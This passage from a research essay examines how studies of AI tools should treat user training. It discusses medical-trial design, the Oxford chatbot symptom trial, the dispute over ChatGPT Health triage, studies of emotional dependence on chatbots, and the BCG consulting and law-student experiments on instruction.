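| Effect of AI during the cases | +7.7 points | +10.3 points |

In the regression by He and colleagues, the interaction was 2.6 points, with a standard error of half a case out of 30, or about 1.7 points, so the true interaction could be anything from slightly below zero to nearly six points. The main effect of having AI during the cases was nine points. An experiment with 336 people can therefore show clearly that an AI system improves accuracy but leave open whether the way people learned changes the improvement.

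The interaction was much larger for the share of cancers found than for overall accuracy. Among novices who had learned without AI, having it for the 30 cases lowered the share of cancers found from 79% to 71%. Those who had it were more accurate overall only because they raised far fewer false alarms. Among novices who had learned with AI, having it for the cases raised the share of cancers found from 75% to 83%. The AI's effect on missed cancers therefore changed sign, as in the invented example, and the interaction of about 17 points was far too large to be due to chance. The estimand for a medical AI has to specify the outcome as carefully as the users.

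However, the experiment doesn't show what happens when people learn to use AI. All four groups were learning to diagnose, and they differed in whether their lessons included AI output. Novices who saw it may have learned what a dangerous nodule looks like, how this particular AI behaves, or both. They must have learned some medicine, because they also did 3.2 points better in the cases without AI. They departed from the AI less often when it was right (16% of the time instead of 23%), but no more often when it was wrong. He and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to a better understanding of the diagnostic task. To separate that from familiarity with the AI, another trial would need a group that learned about the system's strengths and errors without extra practice in reading scans.

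Their second experiment, with the other 240 novices, had three groups and so could not measure an interaction.

### Pragmatic and explanatory trials

Medical researchers have debated a similar choice since the 1960s. In 1967 the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued that most trials were badly formulated because researchers had not decided which of two problems to solve. An **explanatory trial** tests a hypothesis about how a treatment works, usually under ideal conditions. A **pragmatic trial** helps people choose between treatments under ordinary conditions.

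According to the James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, Schwartz and Lellouch began with a hypothetical cancer trial. One group gets radiotherapy alone. The other first gets 30 days of a drug that is supposed to make the tumour more sensitive to radiation. When the first group should start radiotherapy depends on the trial's aim. To find out whether the drug sensitizes the tumour, the first group should also wait 30 days, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. To choose between the treatments, the first group should start at once, because doctors wouldn't delay radiotherapy without a reason.

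Training the control group in an AI trial is like making the radiotherapy patients wait. It isolates the effect of the AI, but it means teaching people about a tool they don't have, which nobody would do in practice. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system together with a training course would otherwise have neither, so the comparison that yields +10 in the invented example is the right one for it, even though that comparison mixes two effects. The result is misleading only when somebody presents it as the effect of the AI alone, or applies it to a hospital that would buy the system without the course.

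The same distinction applies to participants who don't do as they were asked. Some people with access to a chatbot will never open it, and some will click through the lesson without reading. Schwartz and Lellouch thought that a pragmatic trial should count such people in the group they were randomly assigned to, because people will do the same in ordinary use. For an explanatory trial, they favoured leaving them out because they had turned out to be unsuitable for the treatment. Medical researchers now generally keep everyone in the main analysis of both kinds of trial, since dropping people after random assignment can make the groups differ. In an AI study, this approach measures the effect of *offering* AI or a lesson, which will usually be smaller than the effect on people who use it.

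Schwartz and Lellouch believed that researchers were running explanatory trials out of habit when pragmatic ones would have been more useful. To help researchers avoid this, Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) present a chart called PRECIS-2 in *The PRECIS-2 tool*. Researchers score nine features of a planned trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), and few trials are wholly of one kind. They then check whether the scores suit the trial's purpose. The features include who can take part, where the trial happens, how closely the researchers make people stick to the treatment, and whether the outcome matters to participants.

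An AI study might combine features that would get quite different scores. The experiment by Bean and colleagues was pragmatic in giving participants no lesson about chatbots, but explanatory in requiring the AI groups to use a chatbot for every scenario.

PRECIS-2 covers training under "organisation", meaning the expertise and resources needed to deliver the treatment. A trial scores lower if it gives staff extra training or requires them to have more experience than usual. Loudon and colleagues give the lowest score to a trial of ventilator settings for severe lung failure. The trial used extra staff and equipment in academic hospitals, and doctors later found its results hard to put into practice elsewhere.

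However, if the extra training is essential to the treatment, researchers should describe it as part of the treatment, and it then no longer counts against the trial. This seems right for AI too, as long as anyone who relies on the result also provides the training. Otherwise, a developer could call a three-hour course "part of the intervention", report the trial as pragmatic, and sell the product without the course.

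Some training is also part of ordinary practice. *Effectiveness of Iodophor vs Chlorhexidine Solutions for Surgical Site Infections* describes a trial of two antiseptics for fracture surgery. Its planners gave the trial the top score for organisation even though staff would attend a brief training session, reasoning that any new product in an operating room comes with one. The planners of an AI trial that includes the hospital's standard introduction to new software could make the same argument.

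Pragmatic trials resemble as-deployed studies, and explanatory trials resemble trained-user studies, but the match is imperfect. Schwartz and Lellouch were interested in a treatment's mechanism, and training users is only one way to see it more clearly. A controlled experiment with untrained users would also be explanatory if it tested whether fluent writing makes people trust wrong answers.

### Learning curves in surgery

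Surgery has the closest parallel to the problem of untrained AI users, because the result of an operation depends on the surgeon's skill. Surgeons get better at a new operation as they repeat it, so a trial that begins too early may measure their inexperience. If the trial begins late, most surgeons may have already decided which operation is better and no longer want to assign patients at random.

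Surgical researchers deal with this in several ways. They can admit only surgeons who have already done the new operation a certain number of times, which is a trained-user condition. They can admit surgeons at every stage and analyse how results change with experience, which shows both the early harm and the later benefit but requires many operations per surgeon. Or they can run an expertise-based trial, in which they randomly assign each patient to a specialist in one operation or a specialist in the other.

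If every surgeon in a trial performs both operations, the new one is at a disadvantage, because most surgeons will have had far more practice with the old one. The expertise-based trial corrects this bias. AI studies often have the same imbalance. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, many people in the control group had probably been searching the web for years. Some participants in the chatbot groups may have had little practice with chatbots, and none of them could choose which chatbot to use. The result is still a fair estimate of what happens when such people switch to a chatbot now, but it may underestimate how well they would do if they had as much practice with chatbots as with web search.

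An expertise-based trial is possible for AI when the user is a professional. A clinic could randomly assign patients to doctors who routinely work with an AI system or to doctors who routinely work without one. The patients in the two groups would be comparable, but the doctors would not. If better doctors are more likely to use AI, their skill could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Surgical trials of this type have the same weakness. The design doesn't work for a health chatbot, because the user and the patient are the same person, and researchers can't randomly assign people to have a ten-year habit of using one.

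Surgery also requires a qualification, whereas asking a chatbot about chest pain does not. Loudon and colleagues give the top score for organisation to a glaucoma trial in which fully qualified eye surgeons removed the lens with no additional training. Testing skilled operators was realistic because patients outside the trial would have had a qualified surgeon too. Excluding beginners from a surgical trial leaves out people who should not operate unsupervised anyway, but excluding them from a chatbot study could leave out most of the product's users.

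### Can researchers blame users who were never told enough?

Researchers who measure AI's effect on accuracy often also conclude that participants relied on AI too much or too little. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that many of these conclusions are unjustified because the researchers did not give participants what they needed to decide well.

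In their argument, a decision is good if it makes the best use of the information available at the time, given what the person stands to gain or lose. Somebody who takes an umbrella because the forecast gave a high chance of rain has decided well even if the day stays dry. An experiment therefore has to tell participants what they can choose, what might turn out to be true, and how each combination of choice and outcome will be scored. It also has to give them some basis for judging probabilities, such as how often each outcome occurs and how the AI's advice relates to it. If a perfectly rational person could not work out the best choice from this information, the researchers have no standard for calling anyone's choice biased.

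Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see details of 20 flights and an AI's prediction of whether each will be delayed. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, and they lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down one that is on time. Participants who also see an explanation of each prediction follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But the researchers didn't tell participants how common delays were, or exactly what the AI's confidence figure meant, so participants couldn't calculate the chance that a given flight would be late. The researchers could have fixed this by defining the confidence figure, or by first showing participants a set of flights with the AI's predictions and the true outcomes.

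The usual measures of reliance can make a sensible user look overreliant. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a person does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 44 of 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 32 of those. A person who can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones will get the most answers right by always following it. But that person will give up a correct answer in the other 12 cases, so their relative self-reliance will be 0% and they will appear completely overreliant.

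Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, to see how common the problem is. In 39 of them, participants made decisions under uncertainty that had right answers, and all 39 were used to draw conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of those did so only for some groups. Just seven clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers. If participants are paid for speed but judged on accuracy, for instance, researchers may mistake a response to the incentive for carelessness. These experiments came before the spread of chatbots, but the same objection applies to newer ones that withhold the AI's error rate.

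This requirement only partly supports the trained-user condition, because it is different from AI literacy. The sample flights with known outcomes do give participants practice with feedback, and it is hard to accuse people of misusing a tool when nobody has shown them what it gets wrong. But a general lesson on how language models work would not meet the requirement if participants still didn't know how often this model errs on this kind of question. A product that displayed a well-defined probability next to each answer might meet it without any lesson.

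Defenders of as-deployed studies can reply that harm to uninformed users is real whether or not they made a mistake. Somebody who stays at home with a heart attack because a chatbot called it indigestion is in danger, even if believing the chatbot was reasonable given what they knew. Hullman and colleagues accept the causal part of this reply. They write that a properly randomized experiment can show that AI changes the accuracy of decisions even if participants lacked information, though not that those participants decided badly. The −2 points in the invented example would therefore still be an estimate of how AI access affects untrained people, and researchers could report it without using the word "bias".

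The right remedy still depends on whether users erred. If they ignored information they had, better teaching or a more careful design might help. If they did as well as anyone could with what they had, telling them to be more careful won't help, and the developer has to provide better information or a more accurate model. On its own, an as-deployed study can reveal the harm without showing which case applies.

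The reply also assumes that people in the study lack the same information as people outside it, which is only partly true. Real users seldom know how often the chatbot is wrong about their kind of problem, so a study of the chatbot as deployed is right to leave that out. But they know what they want and what they are afraid of. Hullman and colleagues point out that participants don't bring these goals into an experiment, and that if researchers leave them vague, each participant has to guess. One person reading about a stranger's chest pain may try to name the likeliest cause, while another may try to avoid the worst mistake. Researchers who test untrained users can therefore leave out information that the product doesn't give its users, but they should still tell participants what is at stake and how their answers will be judged.

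## What happens when people use chatbots without instruction?

Bean and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,298 untrained adults and checked each stage from the model's knowledge to the user's final decision, so their results show how often untrained use goes wrong and at which stage.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common complaints, with causes ranging from a cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the combined list. Every scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

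The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, used an online panel to recruit a sample resembling the UK population between August and October 2024. They paid each person £2.25 for up to two scenarios and collected 600 responses per group. Besides GPT-4o, they tested Meta's Llama 3, which other companies can build on, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. Participants did not know which model they were using.

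People with a chatbot chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group, who used their normal sources, did about equally well. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers included one, and the odds of success were 1.76 times as high in the control group. For example, if a third of chatbot users had succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

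Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. Participants were randomly assigned to their sources, so using GPT-4o presumably caused the difference. A company relying on satisfaction surveys would have concluded that its chatbot was helping.

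### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
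| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the share of correct answers fell by about 26 percentage points between the model's answer to the full scenario and its conversation with a user. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. More correct answers were therefore lost after the model gave them to users than because it never gave them.

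Most of the conditions the chatbots suggested were wrong, so it would be unfair to conclude that users simply ignored good advice. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Most had no medical knowledge to help them choose. The scoring may also have favoured the models, since an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, and a longer list is more likely to include one.

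The models were less accurate at choosing the course of action. On their own, GPT-4o was right in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Even users who described everything to GPT-4o and followed its advice exactly would have been wrong about a third of the time. The difference in accuracy between Llama 3 alone and people using it was small enough to be due to chance, so better communication might have helped those users very little.

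### What people and chatbots wrote

In the 30 conversations that the researchers read, leaving out symptoms was one of several difficulties. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's reply could be. Two people seemed to have trusted the chatbot because it came across as a confident human. Without having been taught to, another user sensibly tested the chatbot's suggestions against a symptom they had deliberately held back.

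The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the user's message, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

It is often hard to tell whether the user or the model was at fault. Two participants with the same brain bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A lesson could teach people to describe how a symptom began, but a doctor would have asked about that. Andrew Bean made a similar point in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026),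 a New York Times article that ran in The Star. He argued that chatbots should ask follow-up questions and that the burden should not necessarily fall on users.

### Could a test without people have predicted this?

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a set drawn from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. But their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users' success rate was below 20%.

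Simulated patients were little better as a substitute for real users. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three chatbots, in 300 conversations overall. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users did, and chose the right action in 57.3%. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did, whereas real people given the same scenario disagreed.

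The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on the course of action, real users scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. A developer who improved a chatbot on the scenarios that simulated patients failed could therefore have worked on the wrong ones. Exam questions and simulated patients are still useful for discovering what a model knows, but a health service could not have learned from them that its patients would do no better with these chatbots than with a search engine.

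### How close was the trial to ordinary use?

Participants got no more guidance than ordinary customers, so in that respect the trial was a fair test of chatbots as deployed. But they were required to consult the chatbot, used a plain research interface instead of the products that companies sell, and were pretending to have health problems. Dr Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating AI at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may talk to chatbots differently about their own health.

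It is hard to know which way this biased the results. Participants have all the relevant symptoms written down in clear language, which sick people do not. But sick people can answer a question about their pain by paying attention to it, and they have a much stronger reason to continue the conversation until the chatbot's answer makes sense. Fear might make them more or less careful. Bean and colleagues recommend more realistic tests only after chatbots succeed with invented cases.

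According to The Star, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company had phased out the model in the study and that its current models answered health questions significantly better. Current versions of ChatGPT were also about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should help when users leave out symptoms, but they may do less for the people who saw a correct suggestion and did not use it. OpenAI's evidence also concerned the models' replies, and in the Oxford trial good replies did not reliably lead users to good decisions.

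Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. One of the doctors on their team wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of patient triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) with newer models suggested the same problems remained. She did not name the studies.

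The comparison with ordinary sources is also dated. During the trial, few search results included AI summaries, and many people in the control group used the website of Britain's National Health Service. A control group today would see AI summaries in its search results, so even the same chatbot might compare differently with people's usual sources.

Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China have since run a much larger test. They aimed to recruit 6,360 adults and finished in July 2025. The registry record, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, describes the design but gives no results. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, named up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then consulted either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. Comparing the two sets of answers should show how often people abandon a correct first answer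 after using a chatbot, which the Oxford trial could not measure.

However, the Chinese trial was more selective, accepting only people with a good record in earlier online surveys. It also excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes with the chatbot, or under three minutes with the search engine. Real users include people who glance at one reply and close the window. Removing more of them from the chatbot group than from the search group could make the chatbot look better than it is.

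Neither trial had a trained group, so neither can show how much instruction would help. The Oxford results suggest that advice on describing symptoms could recover some of the 26 points lost before the right condition appeared on the screen. To recover the points lost after that, people would have to recognize a correct suggestion among several wrong ones, and general knowledge about how chatbots work may not be enough. A trained group might have done no better than the untrained ones, in which case the fault would lie more with the chatbots than with their users.

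### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it within days of the launch, using 60 cases written by doctors. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. In 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

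That figure comes from only 64 answers about two illnesses, according to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In 28 of 32 answers about a severe asthma attack, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It gave the same advice in five of 32 answers about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Over all six illnesses, its advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Neither figure is the rate for real emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

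The test also involved no patients. The researchers typed in each case under headings such as "Symptoms" and "History". They told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A reviewer objected that real patients do not write like this. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effects of race, sex and the other factors. They also argued that complete, well-organized information was the best case, so ordinary users would probably do no better.

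According to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which follow-up questions provide more context.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the exam-style format caused the measured triage failures. In the first experiment, five models answered questions about 17 new cases. They scored 6.4 percentage points higher when the case was written like a patient's message than when it followed the exam-style format. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation rescues performance.

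They withdrew that general claim after a second experiment, in which six models answered the 60 original cases. They separately varied the wording of the case and whether the model answered with a letter or in prose. Letters could be scored directly, while two LLM judges converted each prose answer into a letter.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct overall | Emergencies under-triaged |
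|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's words | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |

Patient-style messages now gave the best result or the worst, depending on how the model had to answer. The last column again covers only asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Its 50% is close to the figure that made headlines, but the judges had read all the supposed failures as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when many actually told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically named the likely problem, told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, and recommended the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this advice safe.

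The same doctor disagreed with the original researchers' view that the asthma patient belonged in the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues point to the patient's low oxygen, reduced breathing capacity and raised carbon dioxide as signs of approaching respiratory failure. Some of the dispute is therefore about medicine and would remain however the question was worded.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus on their own, not the full ChatGPT Health product. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a different model, a small version of GPT-5, and it may well have been worse than the models in the replication. The replication shows that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format, but not what ChatGPT Health's error rate would have been in another format.

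About 60% of the prose answers made the advice depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. In ordinary use the patient would reply, and the advice might change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one that supplies prewritten answers to the model's questions. This would test the model more fairly but would still leave out the user's mistakes. "Go to hospital if your blood sugar is high" works only if the person owns a meter, uses it and understands the number. Participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use much simpler suggestions. A test of the product with untrained patients might therefore find fewer errors than Ramaswamy and colleagues did, because patients could answer the chatbot's questions, or it might find more, because they would have to act on its advice.

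### Emotional effects of ordinary use

Loneliness and dependence on a chatbot develop over weeks, often without any wrong statement for a user to detect, whereas a medical scenario takes a few minutes and has a right answer. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used two methods to study these effects.

One approach was to examine real use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated tools to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional engagement, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The heaviest users were more likely to report signs of dependence.

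The other method was a randomized trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions seemed at first better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence compared with open-ended ones.

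People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, whichever version they had. This does not show that heavy use caused the problems. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

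The trial was also less natural than the records, because some participants had to discuss personal matters every day. If serious dependence affects only a small minority of users, a trial with fewer than 1,000 people will include few of them, and the average result can look harmless while those few get worse. Researchers can identify such people in the records but cannot use the records to determine what caused their dependence. Neither study included lessons on using a chatbot more safely, so it is still unknown whether such lessons would reduce dependence.

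### People whom instruction is unlikely to protect

Most lessons about AI help people decide whether an answer is true. Someone who spends every evening with a chatbot instead of friends may already know that it is a program and makes mistakes. Overreliance is not that person's problem, so a warning about errors would not help. A lesson about healthy habits might help, but the person would have to follow it when the chatbot is most comforting.

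People in a mental health crisis may not realize that they need help. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) points out that a person with mania may want to discuss a grandiose plan, and a person with paranoia may want to discuss a threat. Neither thinks the conversation is about their health, so a rule such as "don't ask a chatbot for medical advice" would not occur to them, even if they had learned it and agreed with it.

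The chatbots did fairly well in that study. They under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), and nearly all their errors overstated the urgency. But the study had no human participants. An LLM wrote each message, typically 564 words long, to include every fact the decision required. A frightened or confused person is unlikely to write anything so complete, so Weilnhammer and colleagues recommend testing what happens when the chatbot has to draw the information out in conversation.

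Users also can't learn to work around a safeguard that behaves unpredictably. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message, which directs people to a suicide hotline, in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and the researchers found no consistent rule for when it did. In one scenario, it appeared all 16 times when the prompt described only symptoms, but never when the prompt also included normal medical measurements.

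There are further reasons for doubt when the users are children. The middle school workshop run by Clerc and colleagues shows that teenagers can complete a lesson on AI, but the study measured how they answered science problems. A child who is being bullied, or who sees a chatbot as a friend, has to recognize the danger alone and then choose to stop. Younger children may not understand the lesson at all. Many will never receive one, since a child can start using a chatbot long before a teacher or parent finds out. An experiment that first teaches children about the risks could therefore make a product look safer than it is for most of the children who use it.

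Instruction may be more useful for the people around someone in crisis. About a quarter of the messages that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested came from a relative or someone else who was worried, partly because a severely confused person would be unlikely to contact a chatbot. Relatives can also make the advice worse. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation changed 13% of the time when the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% when it did not, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Relatives could learn not to play down symptoms, and to call for help without asking a chatbot first. That would protect some people in crisis, but only those with somebody watching over them.

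## What changes when some users in the same study are taught first?

The Oxford trial could not show how much instruction would have helped, because none of its participants received any. To measure that, researchers have to give all participants the same AI and randomly choose who takes a lesson first.

Few experiments with language models have taught some users first and left others untaught. Some of them taught people how to get more out of the tool, and others taught them when to doubt it. The first kind of lesson should help where the AI does good work, but may do harm where it makes mistakes. Learning when to doubt the AI should protect people from bad advice, though it may also lead them to reject some good advice.

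### The consulting experiment

The best-known of these experiments took place in 2023 at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 of its consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering (how to word requests to a language model). All of them first did a similar task without AI so that the researchers could adjust for differences in ability. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because the top 20% would be praised to their supervisors and the bottom 5% would lose a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonus.

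About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The work had 18 parts, including brainstorming, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this work well when given simple requests. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10.

The other half received a case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4, given the instructions and all the files, would reach the wrong conclusion. The consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

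| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: how well argued (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, access to GPT-4 raised quality by 1.3 points, and the overview added less than 0.2. When business students graded the work, the p-value for the overview's effect was between 0.01 and 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the overview had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant. When students of product design regraded the work, the p-value rose to between 0.05 and 0.07. The taught group was also four minutes slower than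 the untaught group, though that could easily be chance.

On the brand case, both groups with GPT-4 did clearly worse than the group without it, and the taught group did worst. But the gap between the two GPT-4 groups is much less certain than it looks from the headline percentages. The taught group gave 75 correct answers out of 125 and the untaught group 84 out of 119, with a p-value between 0.08 and 0.10 depending on the analysis. A rough 95% confidence interval for the overview's effect runs from a gain of one percentage point to a loss of 22. The difference in speed is more certain, with taught consultants finishing almost five minutes sooner than untaught ones (p-value about 0.02).

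The study also used only one such case, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Brunswik, who wanted researchers to sample tasks as carefully as they sample people, would have objected that a single task cannot represent everything GPT-4 did badly. The researchers picked the case because the model failed at it, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such problems at work. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case. The experiment is still informative about what people do when an AI is wrong, because newer models make other mistakes.

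Perhaps the most worrying result is that memos written with GPT-4 seemed better argued, even among those with the wrong answer. Graders who did not know the correct recommendation rated them higher on clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. The taught group had the highest average score but the lowest share of correct answers, so a manager who judged the memos by their prose would have thought the overview had worked.

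### How could advice on prompting make people less accurate?

The overview consisted of videos and documents that explained and illustrated effective ways to use GPT-4. Because 97.6% of the consultants with access to GPT-4 used it at least once, the overview's effect must have come from changing how they used it or what they did with its answers, not from persuading reluctant consultants to try it.

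One possible explanation is that people who feel competent at prompting hand over more of the job. A consultant who is unsure what to type may read the interviews first and ask the model for help with a paragraph, whereas one who has just watched a demonstration may give it the whole case. Better prompts can also make an answer tidier and more complete, and so harder to doubt, without correcting its analysis. The consultants may also have taken the overview as a sign that their employer endorsed the tool. The shorter working times and better-argued memos fit the first two explanations, but the experiment did not test any of the three directly. The company's platform recorded every prompt, so researchers could check whether taught consultants delegated more.

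Fabrizio Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people facing the brand case would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), adds that it is not obvious which tasks suit the tool, and that its persuasiveness makes it hard to notice when a task doesn't suit it. These remarks explain why GPT-4 lowered accuracy in general, but not why the overview would lower it further, since instruction might just as well have made people more alert.

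### Getting people to use the tool

Almost all the consultants used the AI they had, but many law students in a later experiment did not, and instruction had a different effect in that experiment. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) gave 164 students an issue-spotting exam, in which candidates read a set of facts and identify the legal questions they raise. One group had no AI, one could choose to use a language model, and one had the same choice after about ten minutes of training.

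Only 26% of the untrained students with access used the model, compared with 41% of the trained ones. Trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with the same access, or about a third of a letter grade (p = 0.027). Untrained students with access did no better than students without AI, and they wrote shorter answers. Testing only untrained users would have led to the conclusion that the model was of no use to law students in this exam.

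Chen and Bao tried to determine whether the training helped because more students used the model or because students used it better. They used principal stratification, which sorts people by what they would do with and without training. Assuming training discourages no one from using the model, about 26% of students would use it in any case, 15% would use it only after training, and 59% would not use it even then. Nobody can tell exactly which category each student belongs to, because each is either trained or untrained, so the researchers have to infer the effect in each category from the overall results. Their estimates suggest that most of the gain came from the additional users, but the confidence intervals are wide.

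There is some reason for caution about that conclusion. If the 15% accounted for the whole average gain of 0.27, they would have gained an average of about 1.8 grade points, or roughly two letter grades, which seems a lot for ten minutes of training and a chatbot. Some of the gain may have gone to students who would have used the model anyway, and some may be due to chance.

Training made the law students use the AI more, and may have done the same, in a different way, with the consultants. This helped the students because their main mistake was not using the model at all. If the examination had contained a trap like the brand case, more use would presumably have lowered their grades. Chen and Bao's average therefore supports training for this kind of examination, but not for legal work in which the model often misleads.

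### One sentence of advice

Instruction can be much shorter than ten minutes. *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-sentence instruction with 300 adults who roughly matched the population of Great Britain in sex, age and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Mistral's Le Chat. Participants could send up to four messages to find out about screening for breast or prostate cancer. A random half also saw the instruction, a rule called OARS, which reminded them to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were.

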